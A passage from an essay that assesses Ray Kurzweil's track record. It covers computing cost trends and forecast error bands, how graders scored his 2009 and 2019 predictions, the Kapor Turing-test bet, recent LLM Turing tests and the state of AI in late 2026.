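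Nobody knows how much computing the brain does. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks 200 calculations per second per connection is too many and would use fewer than ten, which cuts the total by at least a factor of ten. Becker thinks Kurzweil's figures may be far too low, because neurons also process information internally, chemical messengers change how neurons behave, and other brain cells play a part. He cites a 2008 study, co-authored by Bostrom, which suggested that the true figure could be 10^26, ten million times Kurzweil's upper limit.

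The range from 10^14 to 10^26 spans 40 doublings, or 68 years at the rate Epoch AI measured. Any forecast of the year in which $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing is therefore much less certain than the price trend it relies on. Whether that much computing would produce intelligence is a further uncertainty.

### Costlier transistors and 18 times the effort

Whether Moore's law still holds depends on whether it refers to the number of transistors or their cost. Tsu-Jae King Liu, dean of engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, and a member of Intel's board, told Becker that the number of transistors in the most advanced chip packages is still doubling roughly every two years, partly because manufacturers now stack them in layers. But the cost per transistor has risen in the latest generations, so the law no longer holds for cost.

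Kurzweil's defenders reply that price-performance kept rising anyway, because designers found better uses for the transistors. Jurvetson's updated chart shows a 10^21-fold improvement over 128 years, or a doubling every 22 months. He says Nvidia's graphics processors, which do many calculations at once, took the lead from Intel about 15 years ago and are now giving way to chips designed only for neural networks. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, also credits specialised design with part of the gain, along with rising transistor counts. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance.

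In 2001, Kurzweil correctly predicted that computing power per dollar would keep improving after transistors stopped getting cheaper. He also expected chips to become three-dimensional, which is now happening, but his 2005 prediction that carbon nanotubes would replace silicon has not come true.

But the curve no longer describes the same kind of computing. Kurzweil's early machines were mostly general calculators and computers, whereas the recent record-holders specialise in huge numbers of simple, low-precision multiplications. Jurvetson notes that thousands of machines lie below his line, including everything Intel has made in the past 15 years. A company training a neural network gets the full benefit of the trend, and a company running its payroll gets much less. (Jurvetson also invests in technology companies, and the last point on his chart was a prediction for 2026.)

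Liu also objects that faster computers don't design their successors on their own. Engineers still need new ideas, and the problems get more complicated as the technology advances. Bloom and colleagues measured this for Moore's law and for the whole economy, and found that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Becker adds that the number of transistors on a chip grew about two million-fold from 1971 to 2014, doubling steadily every two years.

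This directly tests Kurzweil's claim that rising budgets turn exponential growth into double exponential growth. The chip industry's research effort doubled roughly every ten years, but the growth rate of transistor counts stayed the same, so all the extra effort went into maintaining that rate. Better chip design could still have raised the growth rate of price-performance, but measurements since 2005 show at most a slight increase.

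### Adding error bands

Forecasters need not stop extrapolating. Farmer and Lafond tested how far trends of this kind can be trusted. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then made forecasts from various past dates, using only the data available at each date, and compared them with the actual costs.

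Their model treats a trend as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and n is a random shock whose typical size is K. The effect of each shock is permanent, because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost. Fitting a straight line to the data instead assumes that costs return to the line after every shock.

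To forecast τ years ahead, they start from today's cost and add τ times the estimated drift. If they have estimated the drift from m past yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error is approximately

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks that pile up year after year. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift itself, and it dominates at long range because a small mistake about the growth rate compounds every year. (For short records, Farmer and Lafond also multiply by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which makes little difference with a few decades of data.)

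Transistors, for example, have a 38-year record, which gives 37 yearly changes. K is 0.24 and the drift is −0.50, which means the number of transistors a dollar buys doubles about every 17 months. The bracket is 10 + 100/37, or 12.7, for a forecast 10 years ahead, and 30 + 900/37, or 54.3, for one 30 years ahead.

Real forecasts missed by more than this formula predicts, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years follow bad ones. Correcting for this with the value that best matched their tests raises the variance by a little over 80 per cent in the transistor example. A band of two standard deviations, which should contain the true result about 95 per cent of the time, then looks like this:

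| Years ahead | Central forecast for transistors per dollar | 95 per cent band |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150-fold | 15-fold to 1,500-fold |
| 30 | 3.3 million-fold | 26,000-fold to 410 million-fold |

At 10 years, the top of the band is about 100 times the bottom. At 30 years it is more than 15,000 times the bottom, which is equivalent to being almost ten years ahead of or behind the forecast. Even this band may be too narrow, since Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts only up to 20 years ahead. At the longer horizons they found signs that real progress was slightly slower than forecast. The method also leaves out technologies that never improved much, such as nuclear power, whose costs rose.

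The same method gives a rough idea of what a careful forecaster might have said in 2000. The forecast starts from the 2.5 billion calculations per second that Kurzweil's formula gives for that year and uses transistor prices as a proxy for the price of computing. The central forecast for 2023 is about 2.5 × 10^14 calculations per second per $1,000, with a band from about 5 × 10^12 to 10^16. The hardware in the LessWrong table ranged from 5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^14, well inside the band and a little below the centre. Kurzweil's formula gives 10^16, which was plausible but close to the best case, and he presented it as his main forecast. The comparison relies on some hindsight, because nobody had Farmer and Lafond's estimates in 2000.

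*Wright's law*, an older rule, ties falling costs to the total number of units produced, on the theory that manufacturers learn by doing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two approaches and finds that Wright's law forecasts only slightly better, so adding production data does little to narrow the band. When one misses badly, the other usually misses in the same direction.

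### The hardware behind 2045

Kurzweil's date for the Singularity also depends on this trend. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the argument in his 2005 book, he gets the date largely by extrapolating hardware and guessing how much machine computation it would take to transform society. He starts from the claim that $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, then factors in how much the world spends on computing.

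Price-performance is behind this schedule. If it keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the average AI chip will reach 10^17 in about 2041. With error bands as wide as those for transistors, the date could fall between about 2036 and 2052.

Spending has grown much faster than price-performance. In Epoch AI's figures, buyers spent about $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The computing power bought per quarter rose about fortyfold over the same period, mostly because of the extra money. This fits Kurzweil's expectation that budgets would grow as computers became more useful, and higher spending can make up for a slower fall in prices for a while. But two more fifteenfold increases would bring spending to more than half of today's world economic output.

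## The dated predictions for 2009 and 2019, and how they were scored

Kurzweil also tried to predict what people would do with cheaper computers, which nobody can work out from a price curve. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes everyday life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, from how children learn to how couples have sex. The first two of those years have passed, and several people have checked which predictions came true. For 2009, Kurzweil gives himself 86 per cent, while two groups of volunteers gave him 43 and 30 per cent.

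### The marks

Kurzweil first scored his predictions for 2009 in January 2010, after the blogger Michael Anissimov posted seven that seemed to have failed. According to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), an IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Rennie, Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions. He counted 94 per cent of them as successes, calling 89 entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years.

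Kurzweil (2010) then reviewed the list one prediction at a time in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He now counted 147 predictions and judged 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent of the total.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, was dissatisfied with the ratings he found online and organised his own. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013), he asked nine volunteers to mark 172 statements from the book as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. They worked through the statements in random order so that they could not pick out the famous hits or misses. One marked all 172, and the others marked at least ten each. Armstrong allowed some delay, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011.

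*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports 531 assessments by the volunteers: 146 true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false, 172 false and 58 undecided. True and weakly true together make 43 per cent; the published figure of 42 comes from adding two rounded percentages. A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, gave harsher marks, but Armstrong and colleagues trust those marks less because the exercise was not blinded or randomised.

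In 2020 Armstrong did the same for the 2019 list, which he divided into 105 statements. Thirty-four people assessed them, and 24 of those people judged every statement. About 12 per cent of the 3,078 assessments were "true" and another 12 per cent "weakly true", while half were plain "false". The assessors agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they marked false. These were predictions about virtual reality, such as a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch.

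Dan Luu, who criticised Kurzweil's reading of the chip industry, scored a different list in 2022. The list, from Wikipedia, combined predictions from several books that were due between 1985 and 2019. He judged 4 of 59 (7 per cent) correct and said a more inclusive count would give 7 of 62.

| List and grader | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Kurzweil in January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
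| 2009, Kurzweil's full review | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| 2009, Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 43% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia volunteers | same list | 30% | 57% |
| 2019, Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 65% |
| Wikipedia's list, Luu | 59 | 7% | 93% |

### One passage, several predictions

Scoring the predictions as a percentage requires deciding what counts as one prediction. In January 2010, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009, and by the time of his full review he counted 147 in the same book. Armstrong first counted 63 paragraphs and later 172 statements.

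The division matters because many passages mix a bold claim with safe ones. Kurzweil marks himself "Correct" three times for predicting that people would buy digital books and music outright, rent them for a limited time, or share them within a family or company. These predictions were likely to succeed or fail together, so they are closer to one success than to three. He marks himself "Correct" four times for a passage on virtual sex, including once for predicting that the lack of a realistic sense of touch would keep it out of the mainstream.

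The way Kurzweil divides the text into predictions does not always favour him. The book predicts "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel, with sensors that guide the car while the driver relaxes, and adds that local roads will still be mostly conventional. Kurzweil counts this as one prediction and marks it wrong, "about ten years off". Armstrong's list split it in two. One assessor wrote in a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* that they had marked the first part false and the second true, even though the second seemed trivial.

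Splitting a prediction into separate claims can also count one mistake several times. If three claims depend on a first one that fails, a grader who splits them records four failures where Kurzweil might record one. A fairer score would weight each claim by how surprising it was in 1999, but that is hard to reconstruct now.

### "Common", "routine" and "disappearing"

Rennie complains that Kurzweil's clearest successes are often unoriginal and that most of his other predictions have so many loopholes that they can hardly fail. At a conference in 2005, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that people would wear them in their clothes and see images written directly onto their retinas. This was false if taken literally, but it could be read loosely to mean that small digital devices would become popular, when BlackBerry phones had already been on sale since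 2002.

Admirers also credit Kurzweil with foreseeing the public internet in his 1990 book. Rennie points out that by 1987 the French were already using almost three million home terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Rennie admits that a prediction can be correct without being original, but an unoriginal prediction is weaker evidence of foresight.

Kurzweil replies that critics pick a few failures out of a long list. He says one critic named five failures and only three successes. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't apply to Armstrong's volunteers, who assessed the whole list in random order and marked fewer than half the statements true.

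Kurzweil also says that critics misread his words, and in two cases he is right. His prediction that people would use displays built into glasses didn't require most people to use them, and his statement that cables "are disappearing" doesn't mean that they have gone.

Kurzweil scores other predictions much less literally. He predicted that the average household would have more than a hundred computers, and he marks this "essentially correct". His own source put the average at about 30 per home, and including the 30 or more in a typical car brings the total to only about 60. He also predicted that at least half of all transactions would take place online. As evidence that this came true, he cites the trillions of dollars in currency that banks trade by computer each day, though a reader in 1999 would more likely have thought of shopping. He marks "continuous economic expansion" up to 2009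 as correct because he had allowed for "occasional corrections", although his own table shows American output per person falling in both 2008 and 2009.

Rennie finds it hard to reconcile Kurzweil's objection to "myopic" readings with defences that depend on exact wording. The examples support him, because Kurzweil chooses between a strict and a loose reading according to which one makes the prediction correct. A grader could defend either approach, but only by applying it to every prediction.

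### Three predictions under three rules

Three predictions for 2009 show how much the scoring rules matter. Kurzweil gives credit for a prediction if he can find a reasonable reading that makes it true. Armstrong marked ten of the paragraphs himself before recruiting volunteers, and asked whether each was true on the whole as written. Luu requires every part of a prediction to be true.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's mark | Armstrong's mark | Luu's rule |
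|---|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing, and mice, microphones, displays, printers and keyboards connect wirelessly | Correct | Weakly true | False |
| People create most text by dictating it | Partially correct | False | False |
| Intelligent roads guide cars on long trips, while local roads stay conventional | Wrong | False | False |

The scorers' standards differ most on the prediction about cables. Kurzweil's standard counts it as correct because wireless equipment was spreading. Armstrong gave it only partial credit because his office was still full of cables. It fails under Luu's rule because most displays still needed a cable. One reader of Armstrong's marks judged the five devices separately and found one clear success (microphones), one clear failure (displays) and three that were mostly wrong.

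Kurzweil predicted that dictation would produce most text. He concedes that it didn't, but gives himself partial credit because a dictation program became one of the most popular free iPhone apps in December 2009. That seems generous, though he doesn't count partially correct predictions in his 86 per cent.

Kurzweil and Armstrong each count one of these three predictions as a success, and none succeeds under Luu's rule. If Armstrong had split the prediction about roads into two claims, he would have counted two successes out of four. The score therefore ranges from 0 to 50 per cent, even though nobody has disputed the facts about 2009.

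### Who marks, and what is too easy

The two volunteer groups' scores for the same list differed by 13 percentage points. Some of that gap may come from the looser design of the Youtopia exercise, but graders also know different things. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that volunteers may not know about the newest products, while Kurzweil tends to overestimate how widespread they are. Showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and counting how many changed their marks would help to separate these two sources of error.

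Armstrong decided not to mark predictions down for being obvious, because hindsight makes many once-bold ideas look obvious. That is a good reason, but it means some easy predictions get full credit. The 2019 assessors gave their best average mark to the statement that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defends even this prediction, on the grounds that many people in 1999 expected technology to bring utopian changes. The second-highest-rated prediction is more impressive. Kurzweil predicted that people would protect their privacy with almost unbreakable encryption, but that privacy would remain a major political issue, with a database somewhere recording nearly everyone's movements.

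Luu found that the few predictions he marked correct were mostly safe ones, for example that the world economy would keep growing. They do little to support the law of accelerating returns, because a forecaster who had never heard of it would have made the same predictions.

He also objects to adding up everyone's marks. If the marks for each 2019 statement are averaged, only 3 of the 105 statements round to "true" and 32 round to "false". The other 70 fall in between, often because the wording was vague or part of the statement was right. This is consistent with the 24 per cent, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen assessor would find a randomly chosen statement at least weakly true, whereas the average shows how many statements most assessors accepted without reservation.

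### A good forecaster who marks himself badly

Armstrong and colleagues call the 2009 result "impressive". They suggest that a coin toss is the wrong comparison because many of the predictions were specific and could fail in several ways. For instance, Kurzweil predicted that people would pool the idle time of computers on the internet to make virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. Armstrong and colleagues credit the success to Kurzweil's model, which extends exponential trends in computing, and to some skill at guessing how those trends would affect daily life.

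They are much less impressed by his self-assessment. In his own sample of ten, Armstrong found five predictions at least partly true, four at least partly false and one undecidable. His ratings were more favourable to Kurzweil than those of either group of volunteers, but they are still hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's 86 per cent. Armstrong started by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, then updated on the ten results, counting the undecidable one as equally likely to be true or false. This gave an average estimate of just over 54 per cent, with only about a 1 per cent chance that the real rate was 86 per cent or higher.

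Inaccurate scoring matters for later forecasts, because a forecaster who believes that 86 per cent of his predictions came true has little reason to change his method. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil does not make good use of feedback, and they advise paying more attention to his model than to his judgement. Luu similarly argues that Kurzweil kept using the same method from book to book while most of its checkable predictions failed.

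### A score that includes confidence

The share of correct predictions leaves out how sure the forecaster was. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes that into account:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

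Kurzweil gave no probabilities for his 2009 and 2019 predictions, so nobody can calculate his actual score. But it is possible to work out what his score would have been at a given level of confidence. Suppose he had held every 2019 claim at 95 per cent, and count the 24 per cent that assessors marked true or weakly true as successes:

0.24 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.76 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.0006 + 0.6859, or about 0.69

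That score is far worse than the 0.25 earned by giving every claim a 50 per cent chance. Leaving out the undecided marks improves it only to 0.66, and lowering his confidence to 90 per cent gives 0.62. A forecaster who is 95 per cent sure of every claim needs about 73 per cent of them to come true to beat a constant 50 per cent.

The same calculation for 2009 gives 0.52 using the marks from Armstrong's volunteers and 0.13 using Kurzweil's own. Whether he was badly or only slightly overconfident therefore depends almost entirely on whose marks are right.

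A blanket sceptic would not have done well on both lists either. Someone who gave every claim a 10 per cent chance would have scored 0.20 on the 2019 list, a little better than a constant 50 per cent forecast. On the 2009 list they would have scored 0.35, worse than the constant forecast, because too many of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions came true.

### Right but early?

Kurzweil argues that if he missed a date by a few years, his vision would still be "essentially correct", because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. In a film he made, an AI character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. In that scenario, he would lose a $20,000 bet on the 2029 date.

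This is a good reply to anyone who says that something will never happen, but a weaker defence of dated predictions, especially from Kurzweil, an inventor who says that most inventions fail because of bad timing. IEEE Spectrum points out that a company that had planned around self-driving cars or widespread speech translation arriving on his schedule could have been in trouble.

Some readers of the 2019 results suggested that Kurzweil predicts the right developments but expects them too early. If his predictions come true ten years late, most of the 2009 list should have been true by 2019, and most of the 2019 list will be true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the 2019 list will not come true until 2039. One reader gave the ten-year delay a 15 per cent chance, the doubling 25 per cent, and neither 60 per cent.

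Some of the predictions that missed their dates have come true as of December 2026. Kurzweil expected translating telephones to be in common use by 2009, and in 2010 he marked this essentially correct because a few apps had just appeared. Samsung added live translation of calls to its main phones in 2024, about fifteen years after his date. Conversational assistants that answer questions, also on the 2009 list, became widespread after 2022. So did computers that make pictures and music, which he had predicted for 2019.

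Other predictions are little closer to coming true. Phones now transcribe speech well, but most people still type. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but they rely on sensors in the car. They also started on city streets, where Kurzweil expected the least automation. People still buy paper books, which he expected to be almost obsolete by 2019. All five virtual-reality statements that the assessors unanimously marked false remain false.

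A few predictions came true only temporarily and for the wrong reason. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely by 2019. The pandemic made that true in many countries in 2020, until schools reopened.

Adding ten years to every prediction, or doubling the time allowed, would not account for these delays. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed in 2020 that Kurzweil's predictions about software had done much better than those about hardware and biology, and the later successes are nearly all in software. Extra time also helps any forecaster who mostly predicts inventions, as Kurzweil does, because inventions stay invented. If the deadline can always move, as Kurzweil's has for life extension, almost no prediction can be counted as wrong.

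### How other long-range forecasters did

Whether 43 per cent is a good result depends partly on how accurate other people's forecasts are, and few studies have measured that. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, notes that long-range forecasts take so long to check that little is known about which methods work. It contrasts geopolitics, where the limit of useful forecasting may be about five years, with Moore's law, which was a good guide to progress in chips for nearly fifty years.

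Kott and Perconti (2018) collect the available results on forecast accuracy in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. In one study, Fye and colleagues found that 38 to 39 per cent of dated technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer-range ones did. They allowed an error of 30 per cent of the time span, or three years for a ten-year forecast. Kurzweil's success rates of 43 per cent at ten years and 24 per cent at twenty are slightly better than these, although his figures include statements that were only "weakly true".

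Kurzweil compares less well with the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who in 1967 published a list of innovations they expected by 2000. Richard Albright found that about 80 per cent of their forecasts in computing and communication were correct, against less than about half in every other field. Kurzweil's predictions are also largely about computing and communication, but the volunteers judged far fewer than 80 per cent of them correct. However, Kahn and Wiener's forecasts could come true at any time in a third of a century, and most were short phrases, which are easier to satisfy than a detailed scene from daily life.

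Kott and Perconti also did their own study, in which they asked ten senior US Army scientists to score 81 statements about military technology in 2020, taken from books and reports of the 1990s. Accuracy was "quite high", and significantly higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those that move or destroy things, much as Albright had found. However, their rule was generous. A technology counted if anyone in any developed country had fully tested it, put it on sale or used it experimentally. Under that rule, the translation apps of 2009 would have been a success regardless of how commonly they were used.

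Holden Karnofsky, who funded research on AI forecasting, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, science-fiction writers who had thought hard about technology. He explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that he wanted to avoid judging only people who had become famous for being right. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, reports that the three writers' non-fiction predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

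Luu thinks even this is too generous. He found that the successes included rhetorical questions and statements that something "may well" happen, and he objects that Karnofsky excluded near misses before calculating the percentages. Karnofsky says earlier attempts mainly showed how hard such records are to judge, and he refers readers to his colleague Luke Muehlhauser's analysis of the difficulties.

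Some of those difficulties are avoidable. One commenter on Armstrong's 2013 results proposed asking non-experts in advance which of Kurzweil's predictions they agreed with, then comparing their record with his. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* also lists predictions for 2029, and there is still time to assign each one a probability.

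## Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up better than his other forecasts, and he has never moved the date. *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013) quotes him as having "consistently said 2029". La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google* reported in May 2026 that he now thinks the date may be too cautious.

Kurzweil says few people agreed with his forecast in 1999. In RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), he recalls a Stanford conference where a thousand people discussed it and concluded that human-level AI would take a hundred years. This is his own recollection of a debate he thinks he won. But other critics put their reasons in writing, and there is now enough evidence to test both their reasons and his.

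### Hardware first, then the brain's own design

In 1999, Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match his estimate of the brain's computing power by about 2020. He reached 2029 for human-level AI by allowing roughly nine more years to develop the software.

Kurzweil expected the software for human-level AI to come from studying the brain. In his 2005 book, according to AI Impacts, he argued that brain scanning was improving exponentially, with resolution doubling every year. Researchers would use the scans to model brain regions mathematically, one at a time, and check each model against the real region. From the models they would extract the principles that make each region work, which programmers could apply without imitating every neuron. He expected ordinary AI research to advance alongside this work and a machine to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

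The biologist P. Z. Myers complained in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010) that Kurzweil had no measure of how much scientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning it. The complaint is fair, because the hardware half of the forecast rests on a measurable trend in calculations per dollar, while the software half never had a similar trend to support it, since nobody has a unit for understanding.

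### Twenty-four hours of conversation

In 2002, Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he helped start, and if he loses, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. Kapor argued that a judge can ask about anything in human experience, and that people's answers draw on bodies, emotions and childhoods that a computer doesn't have.

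Turing left most details of his test open, so the two men had to write their own rules. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and match or beat at least two of the three people in median rank.

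The ranking makes the test harder than it looks. If the computer imitated a human perfectly, the judges could only rank the candidates at random. If each judge then labelled the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, the computer would pass a trial about 56 per cent of the time. A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. A perfect imitation would succeed 59 per cent of the time if it had to pass two out of three, but only 18 per cent of the time if it had to pass all three. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third will have to decide how many passes are required before the bet can be settled.

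Nobody appears to have announced a result by December 2026. Either man can call an early session if he raises the money for it, and the final session is due in 2029.

Kurzweil has at least been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy, had passed. Kurzweil could have tried to claim the bet fifteen years early, but *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that he found the program lacking, posted a transcript of his own conversation with it and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

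### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

Eleven years later, Jones and Bergen (2025), two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, made a much better claim in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They tested four systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. A judge who guessed would be right half the time.

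When asked which was human, the judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time. They picked Llama 3.1 56 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, only 23 per cent of the time, so most judges were paying attention.

Jones and Bergen (2026) added a fifteen-minute version of the test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which the judges mistook for the human 59 per cent of the time.

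The models needed coaching from Jones and Bergen, who told them to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When they told GPT-4.5 only that it was in a Turing test and should seem human, its score fell to 36 per cent. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model can't win by style alone because it has to seem more human than a real person does. That defence is reasonable, but the result is limited evidence of intelligence because the judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

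Marcus objects in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that fooling ordinary people differs from fooling a trained judge. The results partly support him. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried known tricks for making a model ignore its instructions, and a trained judge with two hours would surely try both. Judges may also do better with more time. Among participants recruited online, Llama 3.1 scored 65 per cent after five minutes and 56 per cent after fifteen, although a gap of that size could be due to chance.

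Kurzweil has not won the bet yet, but the odds favour him. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 525 users answered Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and gave him an 85 per cent chance of winning.

Even passing the Turing test wouldn't prove that a machine can think. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that some people accept that language models have passed the test but still deny that they are intelligent. An AI's work is better evidence than its conversation for the claim that it can do any intellectual task.

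### What AI can do in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's developers certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

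Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

AI has also become good at longer everyday technical tasks. Agents built on the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, at an average cost of less than $3 each. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day.

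The same models make mistakes that a child wouldn't. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues, contains 544 questions that people find easy, adapted from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly on every try. Nearly three-quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading a picture.

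In 2013 Kurzweil told O'Keefe that computers would already be superior if logic were the essence of intelligence, but that people were still better at emotional intelligence, such as being funny. Kapor also expected emotion to be an obstacle for computers. A language model told to act like a shy teenager can now get through fifteen minutes of small talk, and is more likely to fail on a picture.

Whether all this amounts to human-level AI depends on the definition. People still guide much of the work. Alpöge steered the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude overtook him near the end. On a question linked from Barnett's page, forecasters gave only a 13 per cent chance that an AI could, before 2030, follow an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, perhaps because this takes months of sound decisions without anyone stepping in to fix mistakes.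 RIA Novosti gives Kurzweil's standard as a computer that can do absolutely everything a person can, including any job. AI does very little of the world's physical work, so it would have to improve a great deal in three years to meet that standard. If only intellectual tasks count, it is ahead of nearly everyone in some fields but unreliable in others.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that software would delay Kurzweil's timetable. Wladawsky-Berger (2015) called their article, "The Singularity Isn't Near", the most thoughtful counter-argument he had seen.

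Allen and Greaves argued that running today's programs faster doesn't make them smarter. Smarter programs, they wrote, require "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", which scientists had only begun to develop. They also expected progress to slow, because the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. The fall in research productivity that Bloom and his colleagues measured is much the same effect across a whole economy.

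AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs Allen and Greaves's argument as a process of elimination. The software could come from a detailed understanding of the brain, from a direct copy of a brain, or from engineers who build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045. Copying a brain would still require understanding it, because a scan shows how the parts are arranged but not how they behave. They doubted that engineers would succeed from scratch because they saw no sign that AI research was improving exponentially. AI Impacts comments that they gave no measurements to support this, a criticism Myers had made of Kurzweil.

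The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints much of Kurzweil's reply to Allen and Greaves, who had said that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law. Kurzweil answered that many good laws are statistical. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable, and he thought the same was true of individual inventors and technology as a whole. The comparison makes technology look more predictable than it is, because a gas contains an enormous number of molecules that behave almost independently, whereas research projects are far fewer and copy one another. Computing prices have still followed a fairly steady trend, but Kurzweil had no similar record for the understanding of brains.

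His second answer was that the brain's design can't contain more information than the genome, which he put at tens of millions of bytes once repetition is removed. He said the brain's 100 trillion connections come from learning and from copying the same patterns repeatedly. Myers had already objected that the genome doesn't contain the brain's design in any form that people could simply read off.

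Today's AI suggests that Kurzweil had a point, though it differs from the one he was making. A short design can produce something very complicated, and engineers didn't have to copy that design from a brain. The program that defines and trains a neural network is small, and nearly all the information in the finished network comes from its training data. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion adjustable numbers, thousands of times as many as the bytes in Kurzweil's estimate.

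Allen and Greaves were right that understanding the brain would be slow. Nobody has produced the working models of the whole brain that Kurzweil expected by the mid-2020s. But they were wrong to think that capable software depended on that understanding. Engineers built it without a theory of cognition, and they still understand only part of what happens inside it. AI research also moved faster than Allen and Greaves expected. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms have become about six times as efficient each year. Because the 2045 deadline is still far off, Allen and Greaves's conclusion could in theory prove right, but the argument they gave for it has failed.

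In his reply, Kurzweil remarked in passing that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things, but he continued to defend the study of the brain.

### Fast-thinking dogs

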